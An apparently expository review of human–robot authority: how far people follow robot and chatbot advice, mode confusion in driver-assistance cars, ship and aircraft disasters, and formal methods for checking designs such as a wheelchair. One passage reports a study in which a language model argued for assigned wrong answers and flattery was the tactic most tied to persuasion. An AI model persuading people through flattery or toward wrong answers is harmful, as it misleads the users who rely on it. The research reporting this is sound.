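Some of the conflict comes from differences in what researchers measured. Gombolay and colleagues asked people which arrangement they liked, while Saunderson and Nejat compared how often two robots got people to change their answers. Even their unpopular experimenter robot persuaded people to change roughly a third of their answers. Protest is also easy to confuse with disobedience. In one experiment on tedious computer work, people complained more to a robot experimenter than to a human one, yet Chang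 and colleagues describe the same line of research as showing that people carried on with the work. Whether a study reports resistance or obedience can therefore depend on whether it counts complaints or finished work.

The stakes only partly explain whether people follow a robot's advice. Pusceddu and colleagues cite research suggesting that people do so mainly when little depends on it, but in the evacuation study almost everyone followed the robot in what looked like a fire. The Lego experiment and the memory tasks both had low stakes, yet their results point in opposite directions.

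Time pressure may have mattered in the smoky corridor, but the online evacuation also had a countdown, and people there held a single mistake against the robot. The robot's physical presence could explain the difference. Wagner and colleagues mention an experiment in which people threw books in the trash when a robot in the room told them to, but not when it told them over video.

Whether people already had their own answer seems to explain these results best. In Saunderson and Nejat's experiment, everyone had just given one. In the Lego experiment, working out an alternative schedule took about five minutes. In the corridor, many people saw only one way out. Pusceddu and colleagues had 17 people choose the better of two keywords for a set of pictures before two robots gave their opinions. When both robots disagreed, people changed their answer only about a quarter of the time, although the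 researchers had picked keywords that fitted about equally well. None of these experiments varied this factor alone, so the explanation remains a guess. What the robot is in charge of also matters. People might welcome a robot that organises the work but resent one that hands out penalties.

### Advice from language models

Unlike recorded prompts, robots driven by language models can argue for their suggestions, but there is little evidence yet on how people respond. *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* (2025), a pilot study using a Pepper robot that ran on a language model, found that participants thought the robot's voice and gestures had a particular impact. It concluded that persuasion by such robots "remains largely unexplored".

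The best recent evidence is about chat assistants without a body. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, the model was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time and the one that had always been wrong 21%. Without that feedback, the model that had always been right persuaded them 38% of the time and the one that had always been wrong 48%.

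People relied heavily on the model at first, and relied on it less only when they had evidence that it was wrong. This is a problem with robots whose users seldom get such evidence. For example, a wheelchair rider who turns left and gets through will never learn that the way to the right was shorter.

Conversation was more persuasive than just stating the answer, and flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. These results may not apply to a robot that people can see making mistakes, such as bumping into a door.

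### Counting the mistakes that users overrule

A practical way to find out whether advice is still advice is to look at what users do when it is wrong:

overrule rate = wrong suggestions that users reject ÷ all wrong suggestions

In this invented example, two hospitals use the same delivery robot. It suggests which ward to serve next, and a member of staff confirms or refuses. Each hospital receives 200 suggestions, of which 20 are wrong.

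| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| All suggestions accepted | 190 of 200 (95%) | 190 of 200 (95%) |
| Right suggestions overruled | 0 of 180 (0%) | 9 of 180 (5%) |
| Wrong suggestions overruled | 10 of 20 (50%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |

Staff at Hospitals A and B accept the robot's suggestions at the same rate, but staff at Hospital A catch half of its mistakes, while those at Hospital B refuse good and bad suggestions equally often. Mistakes are therefore as common among the suggestions Hospital B accepts as among all the suggestions the robot makes. The robot is in effect deciding there, even though a person presses the button each time. It is also necessary to measure how often staff accept correct suggestions, because staff who refused everything would overrule every mistake but make the robot useless.

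Few of the experiments above can supply an overrule rate. The Lego robot never gave a bad schedule, and neither the museum robot's requests nor the choice of keywords had a right answer. Jones and colleagues come closer, but they measured reliance in the final conversation, where the model could be arguing for either a right or a wrong answer. In *Persuasive Social Robots using Reward/Coercion Strategies* (2020), a study with 90 participants, a robot persuaded people to take the less desirable of two options, but that choice was more a matter of taste than of error.

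The overrule rate at which advice becomes a decision depends on how well people would do alone. If Hospital A's staff would have picked the wrong ward in half of those 20 cases without the robot, catching ten mistakes is about as many as we could expect. Saunderson and Nejat's procedure records the user's own answer before the robot makes its suggestion, which shows whether the suggestion led them to abandon a better one. But this makes people form an opinion first, so they may be more independent in the test than at work.

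This test is harder to run when the robot is rarely wrong. If the delivery robot were wrong once in 100 suggestions, testers would need about 2,000 suggestions to collect 20 mistakes, and somebody would have to judge independently which ones were mistakes. Testers can plant errors in a simulation, but they could hardly do so on a working ward. Even 20 mistakes would give only a rough estimate. If staff overruled none of them, their true overrule rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence.

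If staff catch only a small share of the mistakes in a robot's advice, the cause needs investigating before anyone blames them. If they catch mistakes on quiet afternoons but not during the morning rush, they need more time to answer. If they never catch a certain kind of mistake, they may lack the information to recognise it, and more vigilance won't help. Counting caught mistakes would also work for a robot that asks for consent before it acts, or for a vehicle that receives suggestions from remote staff.

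## How common is the confusion, and what harm has it done?

Nobody knows how often people misjudge a robot's authority in ordinary use. Most of the figures come from studies of cars with driver assistance, and hardly any two of those studies measure the same thing. Investigators have found that this kind of confusion helped cause several disasters, but the best-established cases involved aircraft and a ship. Robots in factories and hospitals have injured many people, but there is little evidence about what those people thought the machine would do.

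### Drivers who did not know whether the automation was on

Most of the research on cars concerns Level 2 automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed but the driver must watch the road throughout. For *Group trust dynamics during a risky driving experience in a Tesla Model X*, Momen, de Visser and colleagues (2023) recorded the conversations of groups of two or three people as they drove round the US Air Force Academy. Before the drive, the drivers watched a training video, practised switching Tesla's Autopilot on and off, and answered questions about it until they got them right.

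Of the 18 groups with usable recordings, eight discussed problems in interacting with the automation. One driver, asked by the experimenter to turn Autopilot back on, answered, "I thought it was on." But these problems also included boredom, fading driving skills and unexplained beeps, and Momen and colleagues didn't count mode confusion separately. The rate of mode confusion could therefore be lower than eight in 18. It could also be higher, since people only talk about confusion they have noticed.

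Another group encountered a deer while Autopilot was on. The driver waited for the car to brake, and took over at the last minute when it did not. The driver seems to have known that Autopilot was on but misjudged what the car would do.

Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025), in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, had 16 people drive a modified Volvo on a highway in Gothenburg. The car offered manual driving, Level 2 and Level 3. In Level 3, a hidden driver in the back seat did the driving, and participants could stop watching the road until the car prompted them to take over. Three people accidentally switched off Level 2 with a pedal and could not work out why it had gone off. Three were unsure which mode they were in after taking over from Level 3. Two of them had expected the car to return to Level 2, which they had been using before, but it had switched to manual.

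Five drivers took their hands off the wheel in Level 2, which required hands on, and three held the wheel in Level 3, which didn't. It is hard to say how many had mistaken one level for the other. Some may have misunderstood the instructions, and in two cases the driver's hands hovered near the wheel, which looks more like testing the car than confusing the levels. Kim and colleagues also counted drivers who tried to switch on Level 3 where it was not available, but they give the number as four in one place and 15 in another.

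An earlier road study in Australia found more direct evidence. In *Driver trust & mode confusion in an on-road study*, Wilson and colleagues (2020) observed 21 drivers on a public highway. Several times, a driver believed the car was still in automated mode after it had gone back to manual. According to Kim and colleagues, these drivers often realised their mistake when the car did not slow down as they expected. In some cases they had missed both a sound and a change on the display. *Is partially automated driving a bad idea*, a road study with a Tesla Model S, had already reported mode errors.

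### What the percentages count

The UK Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) reviews 59 studies of Level 2 automation. For *Do I have it?* (2026), Mohammad, Kim and colleagues asked 1,487 US drivers in mid-2025 whether their cars had lane keeping and adaptive cruise control, which adjusts speed to the traffic ahead. Every model in the survey had both as standard equipment.

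| People studied | Share | What the share counts |
|---|---|---|
| Groups riding in a Tesla | 8 of 18 (44%) | Discussed any problem in interacting with the automation |
| Drivers in Gothenburg | 3 of 16 (19%) | Were unsure of the mode after taking over |
| Drivers in Gothenburg | 5 of 16 (31%) | Took their hands off the wheel when the mode required them on it |
| Drivers in a US road study (UK review) | 90% | Did not correctly understand both the modes and their own responsibilities |
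| Renault employees in a simulator (UK review) | 38% of one group | Did not realise that the system could switch itself off |
| Tesla owners and non-owners (UK review) | About 20% | Thought that drivers could take their hands away with Autopilot on |
| US drivers of recent cars | 17% and 29% | Wrongly thought their car lacked adaptive cruise control or lane keeping |

Only the 19% figure measures how many people did not know which mode their car was in at that moment. The surveys measured general knowledge. A driver can know the manual thoroughly and still miss Autopilot turning off, and one who answers a survey question about it incorrectly may still notice.

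Mohammad and colleagues' survey also could not detect drivers who wrongly believe their car has a system, because every car had both. That mistake is probably more dangerous than not knowing about a system the car does have, because a driver who counts on a missing system may wait for the car to act. A driver who thinks the car has no cruise control will mostly just not use it.

Even a single set of events can produce very different rates. Each driver in Gothenburg had about eight takeovers, or about 128 in all. The three cases of confusion involved 19% of drivers but only about 2% of takeovers. All three happened at the driver's first takeover, so the rate was 19% for first takeovers and zero after that. Because there were so few drivers, the 95% confidence interval for the first-takeover rate runs from about 4% to 46%.

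The rates also depend heavily on the car's design. In *Human-Automation Interaction Design for Adaptive Cruise Control Systems of Ground Vehicles*, 31 participants reported mode confusion with a cruise control that had five modes, 19 with a four-mode version and two with a three-mode version. The most common mistake was confusing "armed" with "cancelled", two states in which the system is not controlling the speed. The Department for Transport describes similar confusion in a survey of 838 Volvo drivers, many of whom struggled to tell whether a system was available but not active, or active but not intervening.

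Experience may matter as much as design. In the Volvo survey, novices misread the display more often, and many of the road and simulator studies used people who were new to the car. The rate of confusion might fall after a few weeks of driving. It might then level off, because a driver who accidentally touches the wheel once a month gets little practice at noticing what happens next. A good estimate for everyday driving would require counting mistaken beliefs per hour or per mode change among people driving their own cars over several months, which none of the studies above did.

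People can also know the mode and still be unable to take control, which is a serious problem but isn't mode confusion. In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, Paula, Bauder and colleagues (2023) made a simulated car brake for no reason while its Level 2 automation was on. Drivers had the authority to overrule the braking by pressing the accelerator, but 25 of the 32 failed to, even though the researchers had given half of all the drivers the kind of information that real car manuals contain.

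### Disasters in which confusion was a cause

On 5 October 2024, the Royal New Zealand Navy ship HMNZS Manawanui ran aground while surveying a reef off Samoa with 75 people aboard. The autopilot had authority over the heading, but the crew thought they were steering. The New Zealand Defence Force (2024), in *Details from interim Court of Inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released*, attributed the grounding to human errors that left the autopilot on when it should have been off. When the ship did not respond to attempts to change direction, the crew concluded that the thruster controls had failed. gCaptain's *Loss of New Zealand Navy Ship Linked to Training Deficiencies, Autopilot Confusion* explains that those controls had no effect while the autopilot was on.

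The most noticeable sign was that the ship was not responding to its crew, which is as consistent with a broken thruster as with an active autopilot. The standard procedure for a suspected thruster failure included checking that the ship was under manual control, but nobody checked. According to DCN's *Human error caused Manawanui loss*, the ship sped up towards the reef, hit it at more than 10 knots and carried on for about 635 metres. The crew regained full control ten minutes after the first impact, when they disengaged the autopilot. The ship sank the next day, but everyone survived.

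Confusion was part of the direct cause of HMNZS Manawanui's loss, but the confusion itself had causes. The New Zealand Defence Force's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025) lists 12 further factors that contributed to the loss.

On 26 April 1994, the crew of a China Airlines Airbus A300 struggled against the autopilot while landing at Nagoya, Japan. The first officer had accidentally triggered go-around mode, which breaks off a landing and makes the aircraft climb. The crew then engaged the autopilot, which began the go-around. They still wanted to land, so they pushed the control column forward. The push did not disconnect the autopilot, which responded by tilting the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to raise the nose.

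The display showed go-around mode, and the captain had noticed that the first officer had triggered it, but the crew did not realise what the autopilot would do when they pushed against it. Nothing warned them directly that the stabiliser had moved so far. When they gave up the landing and tried to climb away, the aircraft pitched up steeply, stalled and crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people aboard. Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission named the crew's poor understanding of the autopilot and the lack of a warning among the causes.

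Level 2 cars generally avoid such a conflict by switching off the automation when the driver brakes or turns the wheel firmly. This makes it easy to take control, but some drivers in the road studies switched the automation off this way without noticing.

On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing were approaching each other at the same height over Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that can only advise pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is too close; the pilots fly the manoeuvre. An air traffic controller in Zurich noticed late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's pilots followed the controller and the Boeing's pilots followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

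The Tupolev's crew heard TCAS's instruction to climb, and one of them pointed it out to the others. The controller could not see what TCAS had advised and did not know that it conflicted with his own instruction. German investigators found that the rules on using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, so the crew had some reason to believe that the controller's instruction took priority. This was authority ambiguity without mode confusion, the reverse of the Strasbourg crash. TCAS was working normally and everyone in the cockpit understood its message, but it was unclear whether pilots had to follow it or could weigh it against other advice.

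These cases show that confusion can be fatal even among trained professionals, and that knowing the mode may not be enough to prevent harm. They can't be used to estimate how often confusion leads to harm, because investigators look closely at disasters and seldom at uneventful trips.

### Car crashes in which confusion is a plausible reading

In February and March 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary vehicles in San Antonio and Philadelphia at more than 70 mph. Three people died, none of them in the Fords. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, in its hands-free mode. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the crashes in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026).

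BlueCruise could steer, hold a chosen speed and slow down for traffic, but the driver had to supervise it constantly. Few drivers would guess that Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph. At that speed, the sensors might mistake a sign or a bridge for a vehicle and cause the car to brake unnecessarily. The owner's manual warned that the cruise control was not a crash avoidance system, but did not mention this limit. The car had separate emergency braking, but Ford would not have expected it to recognise a stationary vehicle reliably at such a speed in the dark.

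The San Antonio driver knew that BlueCruise was on. He had bought the car new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles. Earlier in the trip, BlueCruise had twice switched from hands-free mode to a mode that required his hands on the wheel, and both times he took hold of the wheel within two seconds of the alert. This is good evidence that he was following the mode changes, at least at that stage.

He was watching the road much less closely. The car alerted him to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. In the last five seconds, while the car covered about 165 metres, he looked ahead for at most 0.4 seconds in total and spent most of the rest looking at the navigation screen. The monitoring system still rated him as attentive because a glance of 0.2 seconds was enough to reset its timer.

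The Philadelphia driver had been drinking, was travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone and was probably using a phone. A symbol on the dashboard showed that hands-free mode was on, and the car had alerted her 26 seconds before the crash. She told the police that the car was in "auto drive". She may have believed that it was driving itself, or "auto drive" may just have been her name for BlueCruise.

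The NTSB concluded that both drivers were distracted and relied too much on the automation, and that alcohol and speeding also contributed to the Philadelphia crash. It did not name mode confusion as a cause of either crash. It's plausible that the drivers expected their cars to brake for anything in the way, which would be authority ambiguity like the Tesla driver's with the deer, but a driver absorbed in a screen might not have any particular belief about how the car responds to stationary vehicles. The San Antonio driver said he was paying attention to the road, and later declined an interview with the NTSB.

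A larger set of crashes seems to involve confusion more like that in the road studies. When the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in 2024, it sorted 467 crashes into three groups. In one group, of 111 crashes (24%), the car left the road after the driver had inadvertently switched off Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers. Many of these drivers probably did not realise that they had to steer. Others may have realised but reacted too late, and the count does not distinguish between these cases.

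Such counts are also incomplete. US rules require manufacturers to report certain crashes involving Level 2 automation, but Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. The NTSB thinks the federal database probably misses some of these crashes. The data Ford collected from the San Antonio car also did not show whether the driver or the system had made each mode change, which an investigator would need to know to identify an indirect mode change.

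### Robots in factories and hospitals

Accidents with industrial robots are often harder to interpret than crashes. In July 1984, a die-casting worker in Michigan entered a robot's working area, apparently to clear scrap metal, and the robot pinned him against a safety pole. He died five days later. The robot had authority to move whenever its program triggered a movement. According to the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the worker had taken a one-week robotics course three weeks before the accident, and there were a safety rail and instructions to keep out.

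He may have thought that the robot had finished, since a robot waiting for its next part can look like one that has stopped for good. He may not have expected its rear end to swing towards him. Or he may have understood the danger and hoped to be quick. A colleague found him already pinned, so nobody saw what the robot was doing when he went in. Authority ambiguity is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation.

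Larger counts of robot accidents contain even less information about what people believed. Larry Layne of NIOSH searched descriptions of fatal injuries for keywords and found 41 robot-related deaths at work in the US between 1992 and 2017. In most of them, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker. This could have happened because people mistook an active robot for an inactive one, because a safety device failed, or because a colleague restarted the machine.

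Homa Alemzadeh and colleagues studied reports on surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration received between 2000 and 2013. They counted 10,624 events, including 144 deaths and 1,391 injuries to patients, though a report of a death doesn't establish that the robot caused it. About 9% of the reports involved instruments operating when nobody intended them to. A fault in the robot could cause this, but so could a mode error, in which a surgeon presses a pedal that is controlling a different instrument from the one they had in mind. Because the category covers both, the figure can't be used to estimate how often surgeons are confused.

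Databases like these exist mainly to count injuries and find defective products, so their forms cover what the device did, what broke and who was hurt. Manufacturers, hospitals and employers file many of the reports, and the writer may never have spoken to the person at the controls. If the equipment passes its tests afterwards, "user error" is an easy conclusion, but it doesn't show whether the user pressed the wrong button by accident or chose it because they thought the device was in a different mode.

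The robot's own records may show its mode, the user's commands and even where the user was looking, but not what the user expected. Investigators have to learn that from the user, who may be dead or worried about blame. Memory is also unreliable once people know how the accident ended. Aviation has better evidence partly because cockpit voice recorders capture what crews say to each other before they know the outcome. Investigators know from such a recording that the Tupolev's crew had noticed the conflicting instructions.

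Confusion that doesn't cause injury usually goes unrecorded. A wheelchair rider who waits at a doorpost for the chair to turn will eventually push the joystick, and a picker who does a robot's job by mistake will put the box back. Records are especially poor for service robots in public places, because a pedestrian who falls over a delivery robot is neither a worker nor a patient and so isn't covered by the reporting systems for those groups.

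Investigators could learn more by asking everyone involved, as soon as possible, what they had thought the robot would do next and why. The answers would not always be reliable, but investigators could compare them with the robot's log. If the log shows that the arm was waiting for a part and the worker says it had been switched off, the investigator has found a mistaken belief that neither source would have revealed alone.

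## How can a design be checked for confusion before release?

Designers can look for confusion by comparing what a robot does with what its users expect it to do. Once someone has written both as rules, a computer can make this comparison for every possible sequence of events, but only for one imagined user. Experts can check the design against a list of principles. Testers can also interrupt people while they use a prototype and ask them who is in charge, which covers many people but only a few situations.

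### Comparing the machine with the user's model of it

Bredereke and Lankenau's formal method follows the motto "The user must not be surprised." They describe both the machine and the user's mental model of it as state machines, which are lists of modes with rules for what each input does in each mode. They then check whether the machine's behavior can ever differ from what the mental model predicts.

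In their example, a user knows only three of a machine's four modes. As the user understands it, input a in mode 1 produces response x and leads to mode 2. In mode 2, inputs a and b both produce y and lead to mode 3. In mode 3, input a produces z and leads back to mode 1. The machine follows the same rules, except that input b takes it from mode 2 to mode 4. In mode 4, input a also produces z but doesn't lead back to mode 1.

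| Input | User thinks the machine is in | User expects | Machine is in | Machine responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Mode 1 | x | Mode 1 | x |
| b | Mode 2 | y | Mode 2 | y |
| a | Mode 3 | z | Mode 4 | z |
| a | Mode 1 | x | Some other mode | z |

A tester who entered the input *a* four times would get x, y, z and x, as expected, and might approve the design. Model checking avoids this problem because a program searches every sequence that could occur.

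The program has to look for two kinds of mismatch. The machine might do something that the mental model rules out, or it might fail to do something that the model requires. After dialling a number, for example, a caller expects to hear a ringing tone or a busy tone, and doesn't expect their own phone to ring. The first kind of mismatch would be their own phone ringing, and the second would be hearing neither tone. Looking only for the first kind would not be enough, because a wheelchair that never moved would pass that check.

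A machine that passes both tests is a refinement of the mental model. It does only what the model allows and never refuses what the model requires, but it need not use every option the model allows. For example, if a rider knows that the chair will go round an obstacle but not on which side, a chair that always goes left still passes.

In the notation that Bredereke and Lankenau use, a trace is a sequence of events that a system can perform. A failure is a pair (s, X), in which s is a trace and X is a set of events that the system may refuse after s. A system P refines a specification S, written S ⊑F P, if

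traces(P) ⊆ traces(S) and failures(P) ⊆ failures(S)

In the small example, S is the user's model and P is the machine. The machine can perform ⟨a, x, b, y, a, z, a, z⟩, which is not a trace of the model. After ⟨a, x, b, y, a, z, a⟩ it also refuses x, which the model requires at that point. Either fact alone means that P does not refine S.

Users can only compare their expectations with what they perceive, so the method passes both descriptions through the senses first. REQ stands for how the machine and its surroundings really behave, and REQᴹ for the user's mental model of this. SENSE stands for what the user's senses pick up, and SENSEᴹ for what the user thinks they pick up. The user is safe from surprise if

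SENSEᴹ(REQᴹ) ⊑F SENSE(REQ)

The last step is to discard everything that doesn't matter for safety. Otherwise the search would be too large, and trivial differences would count as surprises. In *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion*, Bredereke and Lankenau (2002) give the example of a wheelchair approaching an obstacle at 81.5 or 82 centimetres per second, where both speeds become "fast". They define a mode as everything relevant to safety that the machine may do or refuse to do from now on. A mode confusion exists when the condition above fails for these simplified descriptions.

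Most other researchers who use model checking require the user's mental model to match the machine exactly. Bredereke and Lankenau consider this too strict, because users who are aware that they don't know what will happen will not be surprised by it. They are right about surprise, but such users still have authority ambiguity. A rider who thinks the chair might do anything can never be surprised, so every chair would pass. The method can find false beliefs about who is in charge, but a separate check is needed to find riders who don't know who is.

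### What the check found in a wheelchair

Bredereke and Lankenau tried the method on Rolland, the Bremen wheelchair, which is a commercial powered chair with a computer, a ring of sonar sensors and a laser range finder added. Rolland steers around obstacles without an order from its rider and then turns back to its original heading.

Rolland's software infers what the rider wants by projecting the path indicated by the joystick onto a map of nearby obstacles. If the chair is approaching a doorway and the path passes to the left of the right-hand doorpost, the software infers that the rider wants to go through. If the path passes to the right of the post, it infers that they don't. If the rider points straight at the post, it assumes that they want to drive up to it and does not adjust the steering. A small movement of the joystick can therefore change who is steering.

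Lankenau acted as the user and wrote down his own mental model, which had four parts: standing still, driving under the rider's control, avoiding an obstacle and steering back. Only then did the researchers work out Rolland's actual rules, so that a fresh reading of the code would not influence the mental model. They took the rules from the source code because Rolland had no requirements document. To keep the search manageable, they reduced the possible speeds to "standstill", "slow" and "fast", and kept only the closest obstacle in the chair's path.

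They found the first problem, the unseen obstacle that stops a turning chair, while writing down what the rider can perceive. The program later found the same problem and produced a sequence of events that leads to it:

1. The rider pushes the joystick fully forward and to the right, and the chair turns right at full speed.
2. The rider sees an obstacle slightly to the left of the middle of the path, still at a safe distance.
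3. The chair stops, because its sensors have detected a second, closer obstacle that the rider can't see.

Bredereke and Lankenau proposed a light that would be on whenever the software was avoiding an obstacle or steering back. The light would show that the software had taken over, but not why. They also wrote that the display should have shown which part of the chair was about to hit something.

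The program also exposed Lankenau's false belief that the chair must be moving before it can steer. A rider can turn the wheels fully to one side before setting off, which matters in a tight space. A rider who doesn't know this will start to turn too late, follow a wider curve and perhaps fail to get past an obstacle.

The remaining problem was that people feel the joystick move at once but take longer to feel the chair accelerate. A rider could push forward and then right before noticing any response to the first command. The researchers considered this harmless at Rolland's speed of 6 kilometres an hour, and dealt with it by assuming that the chair reacts slowly enough for the rider's senses to keep up.

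After these corrections, the program searched about 100,000 states and 300,000 transitions and proved that no other mode confusions were possible. The proof applies only to Lankenau's corrected mental model, and only while he keeps it. He was an expert and one of the two researchers, so designers can learn little from his model about the mistakes a new rider would make. Bredereke and Lankenau admit this, but they did show that the method could handle a problem of practical size, which was their aim.

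The proof is also limited because the researchers removed the confusion about unseen obstacles from the model by correcting the rider's knowledge of what they can see, not by adding the light. The corrected rider accepts that the chair may stop for something out of sight, so is not surprised when it does, but still can't tell at any given moment whether the chair is following the joystick. The researchers themselves say that teaching people about the limits of their senses does little to prevent mode confusion, because they must then keep several possibilities in mind at once. The light is a better remedy than this teaching, provided that riders notice it.

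### Whose mental model should designers check?

Obtaining a realistic mental model is the hardest part of this method. People learn and forget, and they may not use the machine the way they describe in an interview. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) still describes extracting an accurate model from an operator as a challenge.

Designers can instead derive the model from the manual or the training course. Bredereke and Lankenau point out that such a model is relevant to most users because they all receive the same material. If the machine can surprise even somebody who believes everything in the manual, either the manual or the machine needs to change. This seems the easiest place to start, but it won't reveal what people have forgotten or never read, and it doesn't cover bystanders, who have no manual.

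Another option is to replace the interview with a simulated person. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* describes a program that presents traffic situations to a simulated driver and builds a state machine from the driver's reactions. The state machine for keeping a safe distance from the car ahead had 13 states and 52 transitions. The program can seek out rare reactions that might never appear in recordings of real driving. But the state machine describes when the driver accelerates or brakes, not what the driver believes about the automation, so it could not contain a mistake like Lankenau's.

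Designers could also write several deliberately wrong models. For Rolland, one imaginary rider might think the chair brakes but never steers, and another that it steers all the time. The program would then show where each belief first leads to a surprise and how dangerous that surprise is. This wouldn't show how common the beliefs are, but the worst cases would be worth fixing anyway.

### Four causes and five recommendations

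Bredereke and Lankenau derive four causes of mode confusion from the places where the refinement can fail. Unlike Leveson's six design features, which describe flaws in the machine, these causes describe what goes wrong between the machine and the user. The table gives a wheelchair example of each (the second and fourth are invented).

| Cause | Example | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong knowledge of the machine | Rider thinks the steering straightens at standstill | Document the machine's required behaviour explicitly and rigorously |
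| Wrong idea of what matters for safety | Rider regards steering back as a comfort feature and ignores it | Document the safety-relevant behaviour separately or mark it clearly |
| Missed or misperceived events | Rider can't see an obstacle behind them | Check that users can physically perceive all safety-relevant events, and separately that they will consciously notice them |
| Mistakes in applying a correct model | Rider forgets that the chair is still following its own route | Make the machine deterministic |

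The third row contains two of the five recommendations because people can look at a signal without noticing it, as happened to the pilots who did not notice that an indication had disappeared.

A deterministic machine always responds in the same way to the same history of events, but it is deterministic for the user only if the user can see those events. If the software makes a choice for reasons the user can't see, the machine should therefore signal which choice it has made, as Rolland's light would. Without such a signal, the rider has to keep track of two possible states, one in which the chair is following the joystick and one in which it isn't.

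The recommendations about documents look less effective. Bredereke and Lankenau think an up-to-date requirements document could have prevented the misunderstanding about steering at standstill. That seems optimistic, because even seeing the source code had not prevented it. Documents are more useful for writing an accurate manual and for giving the program something to check.

### Checking only the interface

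A quicker check leaves out the user's mental model and searches the interface for features that tend to cause confusion. In *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu describe how Campos and Harrison did this for an infusion pump, which delivers medicine into a patient's vein. Three messages on the top line of its screen meant that medicine was flowing. Campos and Harrison used a program to check whether one of the three appeared whenever the pump was delivering medicine and at no other time. The program found a function key that replaced the top line with a different message while the medicine continued to flow.

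A nurse who glanced at the screen at that moment could easily conclude that the pump had stopped. Finding this fault required no interviews. But Bolton and colleagues note that such a fault doesn't prove anyone will be confused, because the check includes no information about what users know. They also warn that all formal checks depend on an accurate model of the machine, and that the number of states grows very quickly as designers add components.

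*Human-Automation Interaction Design for Adaptive Cruise Control Systems of Ground Vehicles* tested three interfaces with 40 drivers to see whether passing a formal check reduces confusion. The check requires, roughly, that two internal states share a display only if every button and pedal has the same effect in both. A common design breaks this rule by showing "standby" both when the system is armed and when the driver has cancelled it. Pressing "resume" starts the cruise control after a cancellation but does nothing when the system is armed. A driver who pressed it in the armed state might then wait for the car to slow down when another vehicle cut in.

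The researchers removed such conflicts in two ways. The five-mode version gave each conflicting state its own display. The three-mode version changed the machine itself, removing the armed state and the separate state for when the driver pressed the accelerator. They compared both with a conventional four-mode version, which failed the check. Each driver went through ten events with each version. After every event, the experimenter paused the simulation, covered the display and asked which mode the system was in, then uncovered the display and asked again.

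| Version | Passes the formal check? | Wrong answers, display covered | Of these, wrong about whether the system was active | Wrong answers after looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five modes | Yes | 66 of 400 | 31 | 40 of 400 |
| Four modes | No | 66 of 400 | 39 | 33 of 400 |
| Three modes | Yes | 18 of 400 | 17 | 4 of 400 |

The five-mode version passed the check but did no better than the version that failed. Removing the formal conflicts was not enough, because drivers had more modes to learn and some displays looked too similar. With the five-mode version, drivers mistook "armed" for "cancelled" 5 times out of 43 with the display covered and 11 times after looking at it. The researchers think the orange and red text partly caused this. A formal check treats orange and red as different signals even if they look alike on a dashboard.

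The three-mode version did much better overall, but its advantage was smaller on the question of who is in charge. Many of the mistakes with the other versions came from confusing "armed" with "cancelled", two states in which the driver controls the speed. The three-mode version merged these states, so that mistake was impossible. It had about a quarter as many wrong answers as the others in total, but about half as many about whether the system was active. (The second comparison is approximate because the four-mode version counted as active even while the driver was pressing the accelerator.) The simpler design also had a drawback, since drivers who briefly pressed the accelerator had to switch the cruise control back on afterwards.

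The best order is to simplify the machine, check the interface for conflicts, and then test whether people can understand it. Starting with the display may make users learn distinctions that the machine doesn't need.

### Inspecting a design against written principles

Formal checks require specialists, so many teams will rely on inspection instead. In *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) offer 14 principles for machines that share work with people. They drew on 120 articles and revised the list after trials with eight practitioners and then another 13. Each practitioner in the second group scored two technologies from 1 (clearly violates the principle) to 5 (clearly applies it) and explained each score in writing.

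According to the principle about modes, a display should show the current mode, what the machine does in it, what the machine is trying to achieve, and what would make it switch modes. A related principle is that users should be able to predict what the machine will do next. An inspector with this list would probably have seen within minutes that Rolland's rider had no way of knowing when the software was steering. The inspector would almost certainly have missed the false belief about steering at standstill, because nothing on the display was wrong.

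Another principle is to use the least assertive technology that will do the job. Jalaeian and colleagues' scale of assertiveness runs from displaying nothing, through highlighting, recommending, interrupting and a "hard stop", to a takeover. This scale describes mixed authority better than a single number for autonomy does. For example, How and colleagues' wheelchair blocks the rider's way (a hard stop) and then plays a prompt (a recommendation), while Rolland goes as far as a takeover.

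The principle that machines should defer to people is harder to apply. Jalaeian and colleagues argue that users must always be able to take full control, because they remain responsible even while the automation is acting. Their example is the Boeing 737 Max, whose automation kept pushing the nose down while the pilots struggled against it, in two crashes that killed 346 people. But the wheelchair that How and colleagues built for older adults with cognitive impairments is designed to stop its users driving into things. An inspector who applied the principle strictly would have to count this main safety feature as a fault, because it limits the user's control.

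It also seems wrong to hold users responsible for whatever the automation does. Under Flemisch and colleagues' rule that responsibility should not exceed authority, a rider who can't override the brakes should not have to answer for them. Inspectors could instead use the principle to ask whether each limit on the user's authority has a good reason and whether the user knows about it.

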